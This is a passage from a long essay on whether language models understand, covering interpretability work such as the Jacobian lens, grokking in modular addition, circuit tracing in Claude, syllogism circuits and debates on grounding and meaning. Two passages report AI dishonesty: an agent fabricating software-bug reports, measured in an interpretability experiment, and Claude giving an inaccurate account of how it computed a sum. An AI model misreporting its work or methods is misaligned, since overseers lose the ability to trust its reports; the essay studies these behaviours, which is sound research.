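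The Assistant's reactions can also differ from its output. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, then started its reply with the option it had preferred less. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. When they told it not to think about something while it copied a sentence, "damn" appeared in the lens in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the base model. The instruction alone might have caused this, so the experiment doesn't show that the model was annoyed at failing.

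If models reason with concepts they are disposed to express, changing what a model would say about a situation should change how it acts in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it, without interruptions, on reports about software bugs that an agent had fabricated. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, then rose to 0.22 when they deleted 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection.

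### Is it a global workspace?

Anthropic invited three commentaries on these results. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026), who helped develop the theory of a global workspace in the brain, see many similarities between that workspace and the model's. The contents of the model's workspace are reportable, limited and widely available, and deliberate reasoning depends on them while routine processing does not. Dehaene and Naccache are particularly struck that this arrangement emerged from training, even though nothing in a transformer's design separates a workspace from specialised modules.

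They also list several differences:

- **All-or-none entry.** In the brain, a stimulus at the threshold of awareness either sets off widespread activity or quickly fades. The first draft of the research had shown nothing similar. The experiment with blended countries, added later, suggests an abrupt choice of this kind.
- **Recurrence.** Loops of activity sustain the contents of the brain's workspace, while a forward pass runs in one direction. Successive layers, and the tokens that the model outputs and then reads back, may partly make up for this.
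- **A body.** The model occupies no place in the world and receives no signals of pleasure or pain.
- **Lasting memory.** A conversation leaves the model's weights unchanged, so Dehaene and Naccache doubt that it has a sense of a continuing self.

Their suggestions led to further experiments. In one, a text implies France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and the model is asked either to name the implied country or to name a different one. Deleting "France" from the earlier J-space layers hardly affected the model's ability to name it, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. Apparently the model needs the concept to avoid saying the word. In another experiment, the first word of a sequence determined the last. Preliminary results suggest that deleting the J-space interferes with this when other words come between the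 two, but not when they are adjacent.

Butlin and colleagues, who study consciousness and moral status in AI systems, think the evidence for a privileged set of concepts is strong. They are less sure that the concepts form a unified stream, in which each affects what enters next and all act through shared mechanisms. A workspace in the full sense of the theory would also connect specialised modules, and Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of such modules. The difference matters because a collection of useful concepts, each with its own connections, could pass many of the tests without coming together in any central place.

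The lens could make such a collection look more unified than it is. Butlin and colleagues point out that the lens picks directions with large average effects on the output, so we should expect those directions to be unusually influential. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) derive a related bias towards directions along which small changes grow coherently, and argue that this bias explains earlier results whether or not there is a workspace. In *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, the writer Erik Hoel objects that Anthropic's researchers dropped most of the requirements for a workspace and kept those that naturally accompany reportability.

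This is a good objection to treating influence or reportability as independent evidence, but it is weaker against the experiments on reasoning and selectivity. The lens picks the direction for "ant" because that direction promotes the word "ant", which is no reason to expect it to make the model answer "6". A large average effect on the output also doesn't explain why swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes the currency but not the language of the continuation.

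Whether the model experiences anything is a separate question. Dehaene and Naccache expect that question to disappear once scientists can explain how conscious information is processed. Butlin and colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models to come from studying their internals, but remain highly uncertain, partly because experience might require a living body or a biological brain. Deleting parts of the J-space made Claude's descriptions of its own experience more mechanical, but it did the same to its descriptions of other people's experiences, so the deletion may only have removed a way of writing.

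### Replications and a stricter test

The third commentator, Neel Nanda, leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models. He prefers to call the J-space an approximation to a "working memory". A model that solves a problem in several steps has to keep the intermediate results somewhere. If many parts of the network use the same result, it is efficient for all of them to use the same direction for it.

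Nanda and two co-workers built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using only 25 texts. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported, and instructions to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. The multilingual results replicated, but those for poetry and arithmetic did not, possibly because the experiments contained mistakes or the model was weaker. On questions like the one about the spider, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. This leaves open the simpler explanation that the directions for the concept and the answer overlap, as those for "France" and "Paris" might. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and finds the evidence from Claude convincing.

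The Qwen lens also revealed a new pattern, in which Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared after ambiguous sentences, puns and unexpected line breaks. When Nanda's group pushed activations away from these tokens, the model became less likely to recognise a pun. For example, it responded to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" by praising the nutritional value of eggs. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that a concept in the J-space can represent something the model is still working out as well as something it has found.

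Later work on other models has had mixed results. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used the Jacobian lens on Minerva-7B and flagged 25 prompts as cases of suppressed knowledge, compared with 21 for the logit lens. It found the Jacobian lens more useful for reading activations than for changing them. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated the tests on models that run the same layers several times. Of these, only Ouro had line lengths in its J-space when a question asked for them and not otherwise.

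A swap can also succeed without showing which part of a network did the reasoning. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, built small models in which one module has information on who holds each object and another has information on where each person is. To say where the football is, the model has to combine the two. Cutting the connection between the modules ruins the answer whether the first module sends the holder's name, "Jeff", for the second to look up, or somehow sends the finished answer for the second to only pass on.

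He and Wu tell these cases apart with a message from a different story:

- In the original story, the football is with Jeff. Jeff's location is the room and Bill's is the hospital.
- In the other story, the football is with Bill, whose location is the kitchen.

If they insert the first module's message from the other story, a model that ignores the message will answer "room", and one that passes on a finished answer will say "kitchen". Only a model that combines the name "Bill" with its own information about the original story will say "hospital". Their main models gave this combined answer in 97% of cases. But of two other models that differed only in their training data, one combined the information and the other passed on a finished answer.

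The test shows what to look for, but it has not settled how Claude works. Gurnee and colleagues come closest to settling it with their country swaps, in which the same change from "France" to "China" produced China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Inserting a single finished answer could not have produced all three, so later parts of the model must have combined the new country with the question.

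### What the words leave out

If understanding consists in grasping how things connect, these experiments bear on it even if Claude experiences nothing. A swap tests what would follow if one concept inside the model were different, and changing "Spanish" to "French" changes the author, the greeting and the currency to match.

This is also better evidence of tacit knowledge, in Budding's sense of one state behind a family of answers, than the edits that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Those edits often failed when the prompt didn't name the subject, but here the prompt about webs never names the spider. For the comparison in the table, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that hinted at the same concept in different ways and asked different things about it. They still found a component that could redirect the answer, though not every time.

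A defender of Titus's Statistical Hypothesis could reply that "franc", "Hugo" and "bonjour" all occur near "French" in ordinary text. But the defender would also have to explain why each question brings out the right word. A network of associations between words could perhaps select it if the question narrowed down the choice. The experiments show that the "French" direction functions as a concept in the model's reasoning, but they don't establish that it is about the language rather than about the word "French" and the words that occur near it.

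The method's reliance on words also limits what it can find. The basic lens has one direction per token, so "photosynthesis" appears only as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues partly solve this by averaging activations from passages that lead up to a longer word. With these directions, they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change the nationality the model gave for the composer from Russian to German. But a model may also track things that have no convenient name. Othello-GPT, for example, tracks a board without any vocabulary for describing it.

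A model's understanding may therefore not be confined to the J-space. Claude can use Spanish grammar and judge where a line should end largely without it. Skaters may likewise tell from the feel of the ice that it is unsafe, without being able to say how they know. Whether such abilities count as understanding depends on how much flexibility we require. If we require a lot, the model's grasp of line length might count only once it can use the number to answer other questions. Much of what the model understands could lie in the 90% or more of its activity outside the J-space if we require less.

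Even when concepts have names, the lens only lists them. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a claim, a question or a denial. Understanding depends on how the concepts are related, and binding tags like those Feng and Steinhardt found may supply some of these relations, but the lens does not show the tags. The model could also get from webs to eight legs by recalling two facts, that spiders spin webs and that they have eight legs. The swap shows that the model links these facts through a shared concept, but not that it could work out anything about spiders that it had not already learned.

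## Does a model grasp principles or recall cases?

To get from webs to eight legs, Claude only had to join two facts it had already learned. Someone who grasps a principle can also work out answers to cases they have never seen. Sceptics suspect that language models recall cases, or fragments of cases, on such a large scale that the recall looks like understanding.

### A table that talks

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers list every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. When the user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further reply from the user, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far. The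 list would be finite, though far too long for anyone to write.

Block thinks this machine, now usually called Blockhead, has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The brilliant moves are no evidence of the copier's own ability.

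Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. The process need not resemble ours, and Block would call Martians with a very different psychology intelligent. In Block's view, Blockhead's processing lacks a "richness" that Block admits to being unable to define. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if this argument is right about Blockhead, it is hard to apply to a real model, because we rarely know which of the model's answers resemble something in its training text.

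Language models are not literal Blockheads, since they can produce new text. The modern version of the suspicion, which Beckmann and Queloz call deflationary, is that a model relies on how often sequences of words occur and on many rules of thumb based on shallow correlations. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic, who thinks that models interpolate, succeeding on tasks similar enough to their training examples and becoming unreliable on other tasks.

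These pictures lead us to expect different things inside a model:

| | What the model contains | What happens if we change one part | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored replies | A separate entry for each case | One answer changes | No answer |
| Shallow correlations | Many rules that respond to surface cues | Answers that depend on that cue change | Right only if the usual cues still work |
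| A general procedure | A few parts that all cases share | Many answers change in a way we can calculate | Right wherever the procedure applies |

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding and tie each to a mechanism that researchers can look for:

1. Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which one thing can turn up. The mechanism is a feature that responds to all of them, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.
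2. State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. The mechanism lies mainly in the weights of the feed-forward layers. A model can also update its record of a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does with its board.
3. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that generates them. The mechanism is a circuit, a group of attention heads and feed-forward neurons that together carry out a reusable calculation.

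Induction heads are circuits that can continue any repeated sequence, but Beckmann and Queloz don't count this as principled understanding because copying does not connect any facts.

They present the three kinds of understanding as a hierarchy, with grasping principles at the top. But their main example of grasping a principle is a network that has learned no contingent facts about the world, so this third kind of understanding doesn't seem to require the second, which is knowledge of such facts.

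### Addition on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 with a modulus of 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to do modular addition with a modulus of 113. Their main network had a single block, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

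The network soon got all the training examples right but did badly on examples it hadn't seen, as a table of stored answers would. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

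Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is worth 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for 270 degrees, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 150. If a and b are the two angles, then

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

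sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the angle for 2. The two angles add up to 420 degrees, but a full turn doesn't change a cosine or a sine, so the network never has to subtract 12.

It still has to turn the result into a prediction. For every possible answer, with angle c, it computes a score:

cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c

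The right answer, 2, scores 1, and its neighbours, 1 and 3, each score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the dial, the neighbours would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 for a confident prediction. The network solves this by using several clocks that run at different speeds. Suppose a second clock moves 150 degrees per hour. The right answer again scores 1, but its neighbours now score −0.87. When we add the scores from both clocks, the right answer totals 2, each neighbour totals 0, and no wrong answer totals more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five speeds.

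The first evidence for this method was that the network's weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves. If the network used the method, its output should depend on only ten directions in the activations of its 512 neurons, a cosine and a sine for each of the five speeds. The researchers tested this by deleting parts of the activations. When they kept only these ten directions, the loss fell by half. When they deleted the ten directions instead, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing. They also removed individual speeds from the network's output, and found that removing any of the five did serious damage while removing any other speed did none.

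The researchers used the same kind of deletion to follow the method as it developed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. The clock method then developed until about pass 9,400, although performance on new pairs hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes those answers as noise that hampered the general method.

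The networks grokked only when trained with weight decay or something similar. Weight decay penalises large weights, which favours a compact method over thousands of separate entries. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) cites later work in which networks learned a different method for the same sums, called "pizza", or used several methods in parallel. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method in a network that does modular addition with images.

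Beckmann and Queloz regard the clock method as principled understanding because it replaces thousands of separate facts with a rule that explains them and covers new cases. I think that's right, but the network's understanding is very narrow. On the "What if things had been different?" test, it can handle only a different pair of numbers. It cannot subtract, or say what the answer would be if the modulus were 12. It also cannot tell that it is dealing with numbers, because its inputs are 113 arbitrary tokens, and it would have learned the same method for any 113 symbols that combine in the same way.

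### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the study that found features shared by "small" and "petit", traced parts of how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its answers. It used a method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). The method builds a more interpretable copy of the model and maps how the copy's features affect one another on a single prompt. Because the copy is imperfect, the map is only a hypothesis, which the researchers then test on the original model.

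Claude completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A map of the model's internal features showed two steps, which a memorised answer would not need. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

The results of the interventions mostly matched the map. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, recorded from a prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas, Claude answered "Sacramento". If Claude had only looked up the whole question as a single entry in a table, there would have been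 no separate representation of Texas to replace.

Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut that operated alongside the two steps. Claude therefore seems to have partly worked out the answer and partly recalled it, and the output "Austin" doesn't show how much each contributed. The researchers report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they draw their published examples from these successes. The example therefore shows that the model can reason in two steps, but not how often it does.

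### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses parallel routes for addition. For 36 + 59, one route estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other route uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to an answer ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

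The last-digit feature works like an entry in an addition table, and many people know by heart that 6 + 9 is 15. But the model doesn't use this entry only for written sums. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes are annual and began around 1960, so the year of publication should end in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

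The model therefore memorises some small facts and applies them through a fairly general procedure. It must first recognise that a citation calls for addition, and researchers do not yet know how it does so.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But when they traced how it had computed the sum in that conversation, they found the same features as before and no sign of carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

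The reply correctly explains why the answer is 95 but misdescribes how the model reached it. This is much stronger evidence against the model's knowledge of itself than against its grasp of addition. A child who knows by heart that 6 + 9 is 15 can't describe how their memory produced the answer either, but the child could say they just remembered it. Claude described steps that apparently never took place.

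This mismatch means that researchers can't use a model's explanation as evidence of its method. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gives another example, in which Claude settled on the number a calculation should end with and then worked out steps that would lead there. However, the intermediate results of a longer sum appeared in Claude Opus 4.5's J-space, so a model may be able to say which numbers it passed through but not how it got from one to the next.

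### When beliefs interfere with logic

A general procedure can also lose out to other mechanisms. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 Medium prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and checked whether it gave C a higher probability than B. They found a circuit that works roughly like this:

1. Some early heads repeat the first premise, which makes B more probable.
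2. Induction heads detect that B has occurred twice, and a later head suppresses it.
3. Other heads carry C to the end of the prompt.

On arguments written with letters, this circuit alone restored the model's full performance after the researchers disabled all other heads. The circuit also did well on arguments with true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." When the premises were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond", the model still needed the circuit, but the circuit alone could not restore the model's performance.

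Kim and colleagues attribute this to other heads that bring in knowledge about the world. To test this, they changed only the subject, which should not affect whether C is a better answer than B. The change had almost no effect on average with letters, but with words it reduced the right answer's lead by 0.66 logits, although the effect varied a lot between examples.

Even without this interference, the circuit falls short of a principle of logic. It ignores what the words mean, as logic requires, but it seems to depend on their order. Given "All dogs are animals. All dogs are mammals. Therefore, all animals are", a mechanism that suppresses the repeated word and copies the last one would presumably favour "mammals", which doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms of argument, so we don't know what the circuit does here. But the model's accuracy on those forms ranged from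 4% to 84%, and a model that had grasped why such arguments are valid should not vary so much.

Some newer models do better, though size alone doesn't explain it, since a Pythia model with a billion weights did worse than one with 410 million. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, got 99% of the arguments with true premises right and 90% of those with false ones. Researchers were still working on the remaining gap in 2026, when the SemEval competition included a task on it. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring rule:

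Score = Accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

The content effect (CE) measures how much a system's judgments depend on whether an argument is believable. A system with an accuracy of 90 scores 90 if its CE is 0, but about 26 if its CE is 10. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) says there is still no simple and effective way to separate content from logic. It reduces each argument to its logical structure before judging it. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) uses a language model to translate the sentences into formulas and a conventional theorem prover to decide whether the argument is valid.

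People make the same kind of mistake. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites decades of experiments in which people judged whether arguments were valid partly by whether they believed them. If people can make this mistake and still have some understanding of logic, then the mistake alone doesn't show that models have none.

### Small changes and new puzzles

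Another argument from careful sceptics is that superficial changes to the wording or structure of a task can make a model's performance collapse, as Millière and Buckner report. If the model had grasped the principle behind the task, these changes should not matter. This is a good argument against a particular model on a particular task, once we have ruled out other reasons for the failure. Extending it to language models in general is risky because they improve so quickly.

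Each ARC-AGI puzzle gives a few examples of an unstated rule, which the solver has to find and apply to a new case. Beckmann and Queloz used the puzzles to distinguish crystallized understanding, which training has fixed in the weights, from fluid understanding, which would let a model discover a new principle on the spot. They thought models were fairly weak at fluid understanding, but models' scores on the puzzles have since risen a great deal, and harder versions have followed.

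Sceptics can therefore no longer say that models simply fail at puzzles of this kind. But the scores don't show how a model finds the rules. It might combine thousands of familiar patterns, or do something closer to forming and testing a hypothesis. Researchers have traced circuits mostly in much smaller or older models, so the strongest evidence of ability and the best evidence about mechanisms come from different systems.

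### Does understanding have to be unified?

Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel. They cite Merullo and colleagues (2025), who separated weights that matter for many inputs from weights that matter for only a few. Removing the second group suppressed verbatim recitation and made the model worse at answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions about a text in the prompt. Recall and more general abilities therefore seem to depend on partly different weights.

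Someone could object that a mixture like this isn't understanding, because a person who really understands a subject can explain a great deal with a few principles. According to Beckmann and Queloz, people use plenty of shortcuts too, but can override a shortcut when they notice that it conflicts with a principle. In their view, language models show little sign of such central control.

Using parallel mechanisms doesn't by itself count against understanding, however. Each of the five clocks in modular addition gives an ambiguous answer, but together they give the right one. The same is true of the two routes by which Claude adds 36 and 59. In these cases, the understanding, if there is any, belongs to the combination. In the syllogisms, the mechanisms compete, and what the model has learned about pilots can outweigh what follows from the premises. Patchiness counts against understanding mainly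 when a shortcut and a principle give different answers and the model's answer follows the shortcut.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models can have real understanding but that we should trust it less than a person's, since good answers don't reveal which mechanism produced them. This seems reasonable if understanding comes in degrees and varies by subject. A model might have a circuit that relates the thickness of ice to the load it can bear, and still tell a walker that a pond is safe because the question resembled many others with that answer. It would be odd to say that this model understands nothing about ice, but the walker needs the model to use that understanding, and we would have to look inside the model to find out whether it did.

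## Can states learned from text be about the world?

A circuit that relates the thickness of ice to the load it can bear would give a model some understanding of ice only if the circuit were about ice. A model trained only on text has had no contact with ice. It has processed the word "ice" near words such as "pond", "thaw" and "skate", and those words near others, so its internal states might track only how words are used together.

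### A dictionary without translations

Suppose somebody who speaks no Finnish tries to learn it from a dictionary written only in Finnish. The entry for "jää" contains "vesi", the entry for "vesi" contains "neste", and so on. The learner could memorise the whole book and still not know that "jää" means ice. A Finn can use the same dictionary because she already connects some of its words with things.

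Harnad (1990) used a Chinese dictionary to illustrate the symbol grounding problem, which is to explain how a system's symbols could mean something without relying on an interpreter who already understands them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises the same problem for language models. Training gives similar words nearby vectors, so the vectors are less arbitrary than the strings in a dictionary. But the closeness of the vectors for "ice" and "water" does not connect either vector to actual ice or water.

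Harnad's solution was to link symbols to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only links one internal representation to another, and we would still have to explain why the sensory one is about ice. They point out that researchers also use "grounding" for links between words, for links between a text and a database, and for the work two speakers do to make sure they understand each other. None of these solves Harnad's problem, which requires a link between a representation and the thing it represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this link referential grounding.

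### The octopus

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to apply the worry to language models. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself, without knowing that the signals for "coconut" have anything to do with coconuts.

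We can set out the argument in four steps:

1. A system trained only on text receives only the form of language, which is to say strings of characters.
2. Meaning is a relation between this form and something outside language. Bender and Koller have in mind what a speaker intends to communicate.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
4. Therefore, a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

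Bender and Koller also predicted that the castaways would discover the octopus when one of them asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models now often answer such questions plausibly, so they retell the story with an octopus that the castaways may never detect. The argument still holds after this change because its conclusion is about what the messages mean rather than how convincing they are.

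The argument depends mostly on step 3, which we can read in two ways. It might mean that text carries no information about the world, which is false. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) compares text to the movements of the moon. We can build a theory of gravity from those movements because gravity produced them. Similarly, people who deal with ice and coconuts produced the text that models learn from.

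More plausibly, text can reveal a pattern without showing which things the pattern belongs to. Suppose a story gives invented names to a real family in which a woman has two daughters, one of whom has a son. A reader could work out how everyone in the story is related and still not know which family it describes, because many families have the same structure.

Specialists disagree about the conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

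### Meaning as a role

Piantadosi and Hill reject step 2. They argue that a word's meaning comes mainly from how its concept relates to other concepts, and that reference to things is optional. "Justice" has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine" cannot have one, but both terms are meaningful. People also use f = ma to reason about forces, although most could say little about what force or mass ultimately is.

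Their best example is the postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see, or stamps that intelligent ants make from scented chemicals. Nobody has considered all these possibilities in advance, so when we learned the word, we can't have learned a list of the things that count as stamps. These stamps all have the same role. Somebody pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. If the idea of payment grows to include credit cards, the idea of a stamp changes with it.

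On this view, a model that connects stamps with letters, payment and delivery in the right ways has acquired part of the meaning of "stamp". Whether it has done so depends on how its internal states relate to one another, and we cannot infer those relations from its training objective or the kind of data it received. Piantadosi and Hill compare the octopus, which could not pick out a coconut, to people who do not know that water is H₂O and so lack part of the concept of water but still have the rest.

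Millière and Buckner list several difficulties for this theory, including holism. If the meaning of "ice" depends on its relations to all other concepts, then learning one new fact about skating slightly changes what "ice" means, and no two people mean exactly the same thing by it. Piantadosi and Hill could reply that two people's concepts only have to be similar. They already treat the discovery that water is H₂O as enriching an old concept rather than creating a new one. But then they need a measure of similarity, and some way to tell a disagreement about ice from a difference in what two people mean by the word.

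Truth is a bigger difficulty, because whether "The ice will not hold you" is true depends on a particular pond. Relations among concepts can show that the sentence follows from "the ice is a centimetre thick", but they do not by themselves connect either sentence to the pond. The invented names raised the same problem. Piantadosi and Hill hold that somebody can determine the reference because they possess the right relations. That seems right for a person on the shore, who can look at the pond and apply what she knows, but the octopus has nothing to apply those relations to.

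In Ned Block's 1986 version of conceptual role theory, a concept's role includes how it connects what the system perceives with what it does. Language models don't have perception and behaviour in any straightforward sense. We could count incoming tokens as perception and outgoing tokens as behaviour, but then the role of "ice" would begin and end in text. Piantadosi and Hill therefore leave out of their theory the link to perception and behaviour outside language. They accept that perception and agency might give machines a richer understanding, but do not think meaning requires them.

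An unsigned blog post, *Language Models and Meaning*, questions whether text can reveal even the relations among concepts. It argues that "A scalpel is a surgical instrument" is true by definition while "A scalpel is sharp" is a fact about scalpels, but that both are merely probable strings to a model. This objection seems weaker, because writers mention blunt scalpels much more readily than scalpels that are not instruments, so text does contain evidence of the difference. People also often find it hard to separate definition from fact, as with the equation f = ma.

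The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz, in *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026), agrees with the sceptics that a model's vectors have no content beyond their relations to one another, but concludes that human language doesn't get its meaning from the world either. On this account, words mean something by producing further words, images and coordinated action. The success of language models shows that text is predictable from text, but not why. One good explanation is that the writers were describing the same world. An account of how one sentence leads to another also leaves out whether a sentence is true, which matters to a walker who hears "The ice will not hold you."

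### A job to do

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept step 2 but reject step 3. They build on the conditions for content that the Othello experiments helped to test, and argue that an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has the function of carrying that information.

They think the information condition is easy to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it through a chain of other people. A language model is one more link in such a chain. Unlike a person's, its connection to the world is entirely indirect, but an indirect connection can still carry information.

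The function is harder to establish. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping kept earlier animals with hearts alive. According to the theories Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on, carrying information about ice is likewise a state's function if training keeps the state because it carries that information.

Their main argument concerns post-training, when developers reward replies for being accurate as well as helpful and harmless. Suppose one state in a model rises when a text describes ice that is too thin to walk on, and another rises when the text merely sounds anxious. If the model is rewarded for correct advice about ponds, training will tend to strengthen the first state's influence because of how ice behaves. The model may still make mistakes, since a state must have the right function to be about the world but need not perform it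 perfectly.

Grindrod objects to this argument in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024). The models are impressive because of their pretraining, so it would be odd if a fairly marginal later procedure determined whether their states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having content, since very simple animals have states with content and a complex system could produce impressive text without any. Grindrod prefers to apply theories of what gives words their meaning, on which a model might inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text.

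Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the appeal to functions altogether. Cojocariu argues that organisms achieve grounding when they encounter a world that matters to them, and that language coordinates with this connection but cannot create it. This view would exclude language models however developers trained them. But anyone who accepts it has to explain why a state can't be right or wrong about ice unless ice matters to the system, which theories of function deny.

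### Can predicting text give a state that job?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining might be enough in some domains. Descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe, so a model can save a lot of space by working out the situation first. Suppose ice comes in ten thicknesses, people can describe each in a thousand ways, and any of fifty questions might follow. Memorising every combination would take 500,000 entries. A model that sorted the 10,000 descriptions by thickness and then stored fifty answers for each thickness would need only 10,500. Othello-GPT seems to have saved space in this way by learning to track the board.

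In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), Butlin argues that language models cannot understand human languages because they perform only linguistic tasks. A model whose task is to continue a text succeeds if it continues the text correctly, whatever the facts are. Butlin is more optimistic about chatbots that have some further purpose. If a chatbot's job is to diagnose users, for example, its success depends on facts about their health.

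The doubt is serious because text contains false sentences. People often repeat that lightning never strikes the same place twice, although it does, so pretraining rewards a high probability for "twice" after "Lightning never strikes the same place". Where what people write differs from the facts, pretraining favours states that track what people write. This problem did not arise for Othello-GPT, because a list of legal moves fixes the position of every disc. The general argument that a model trained to predict words cannot represent the world is a version of the redescription fallacy, and Goldstein and Levinstein reject it. A model may well predict text better if it separately tracks what is true and what people say. But we can't assume that a state which usually coincides with the truth has the function of tracking it.

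Post-training reduces this problem without removing it. When people rank replies, the reward depends directly on what they believe and only indirectly on the facts. If most of them think that lightning never strikes twice, a model that agrees with them scores higher. Developers may intend to reward accuracy, but on a theory that derives functions from selection, a state's function depends on what actually affected training. A state could therefore have the function of tracking what raters will accept. Rewards that don't depend on anyone's opinion would give a stronger case for states that are about the world. A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, although those tests concern programs and mathematics rather than physical things such as ponds.

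The appeal to history also has a strange consequence, which Coelho Mollo and Millière accept. If an untrained network happened by coincidence to have exactly the same weights as a trained one, the two would give the same answers and respond identically to every intervention. On their view, only the trained network's states would be about anything, although a little further training would begin to give the other network's states functions too. If that is right, examining a model's activations can never settle their content without facts about how the model came to have them. Readers who find this unacceptable have a reason to prefer conceptual role theory, on which the two networks' states have the same meanings.

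Fairly simple systems can also have content of this kind. In a comment on a Brains Blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, a reader objects that engineers also select the internal states of an ordinary control device because those states guide it to success. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that some simple devices have states with content, because they do not claim that content amounts to understanding. Nobody thinks, for example, that the neurons that represent edges in a scene understand edges.

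### Maps and colours from text

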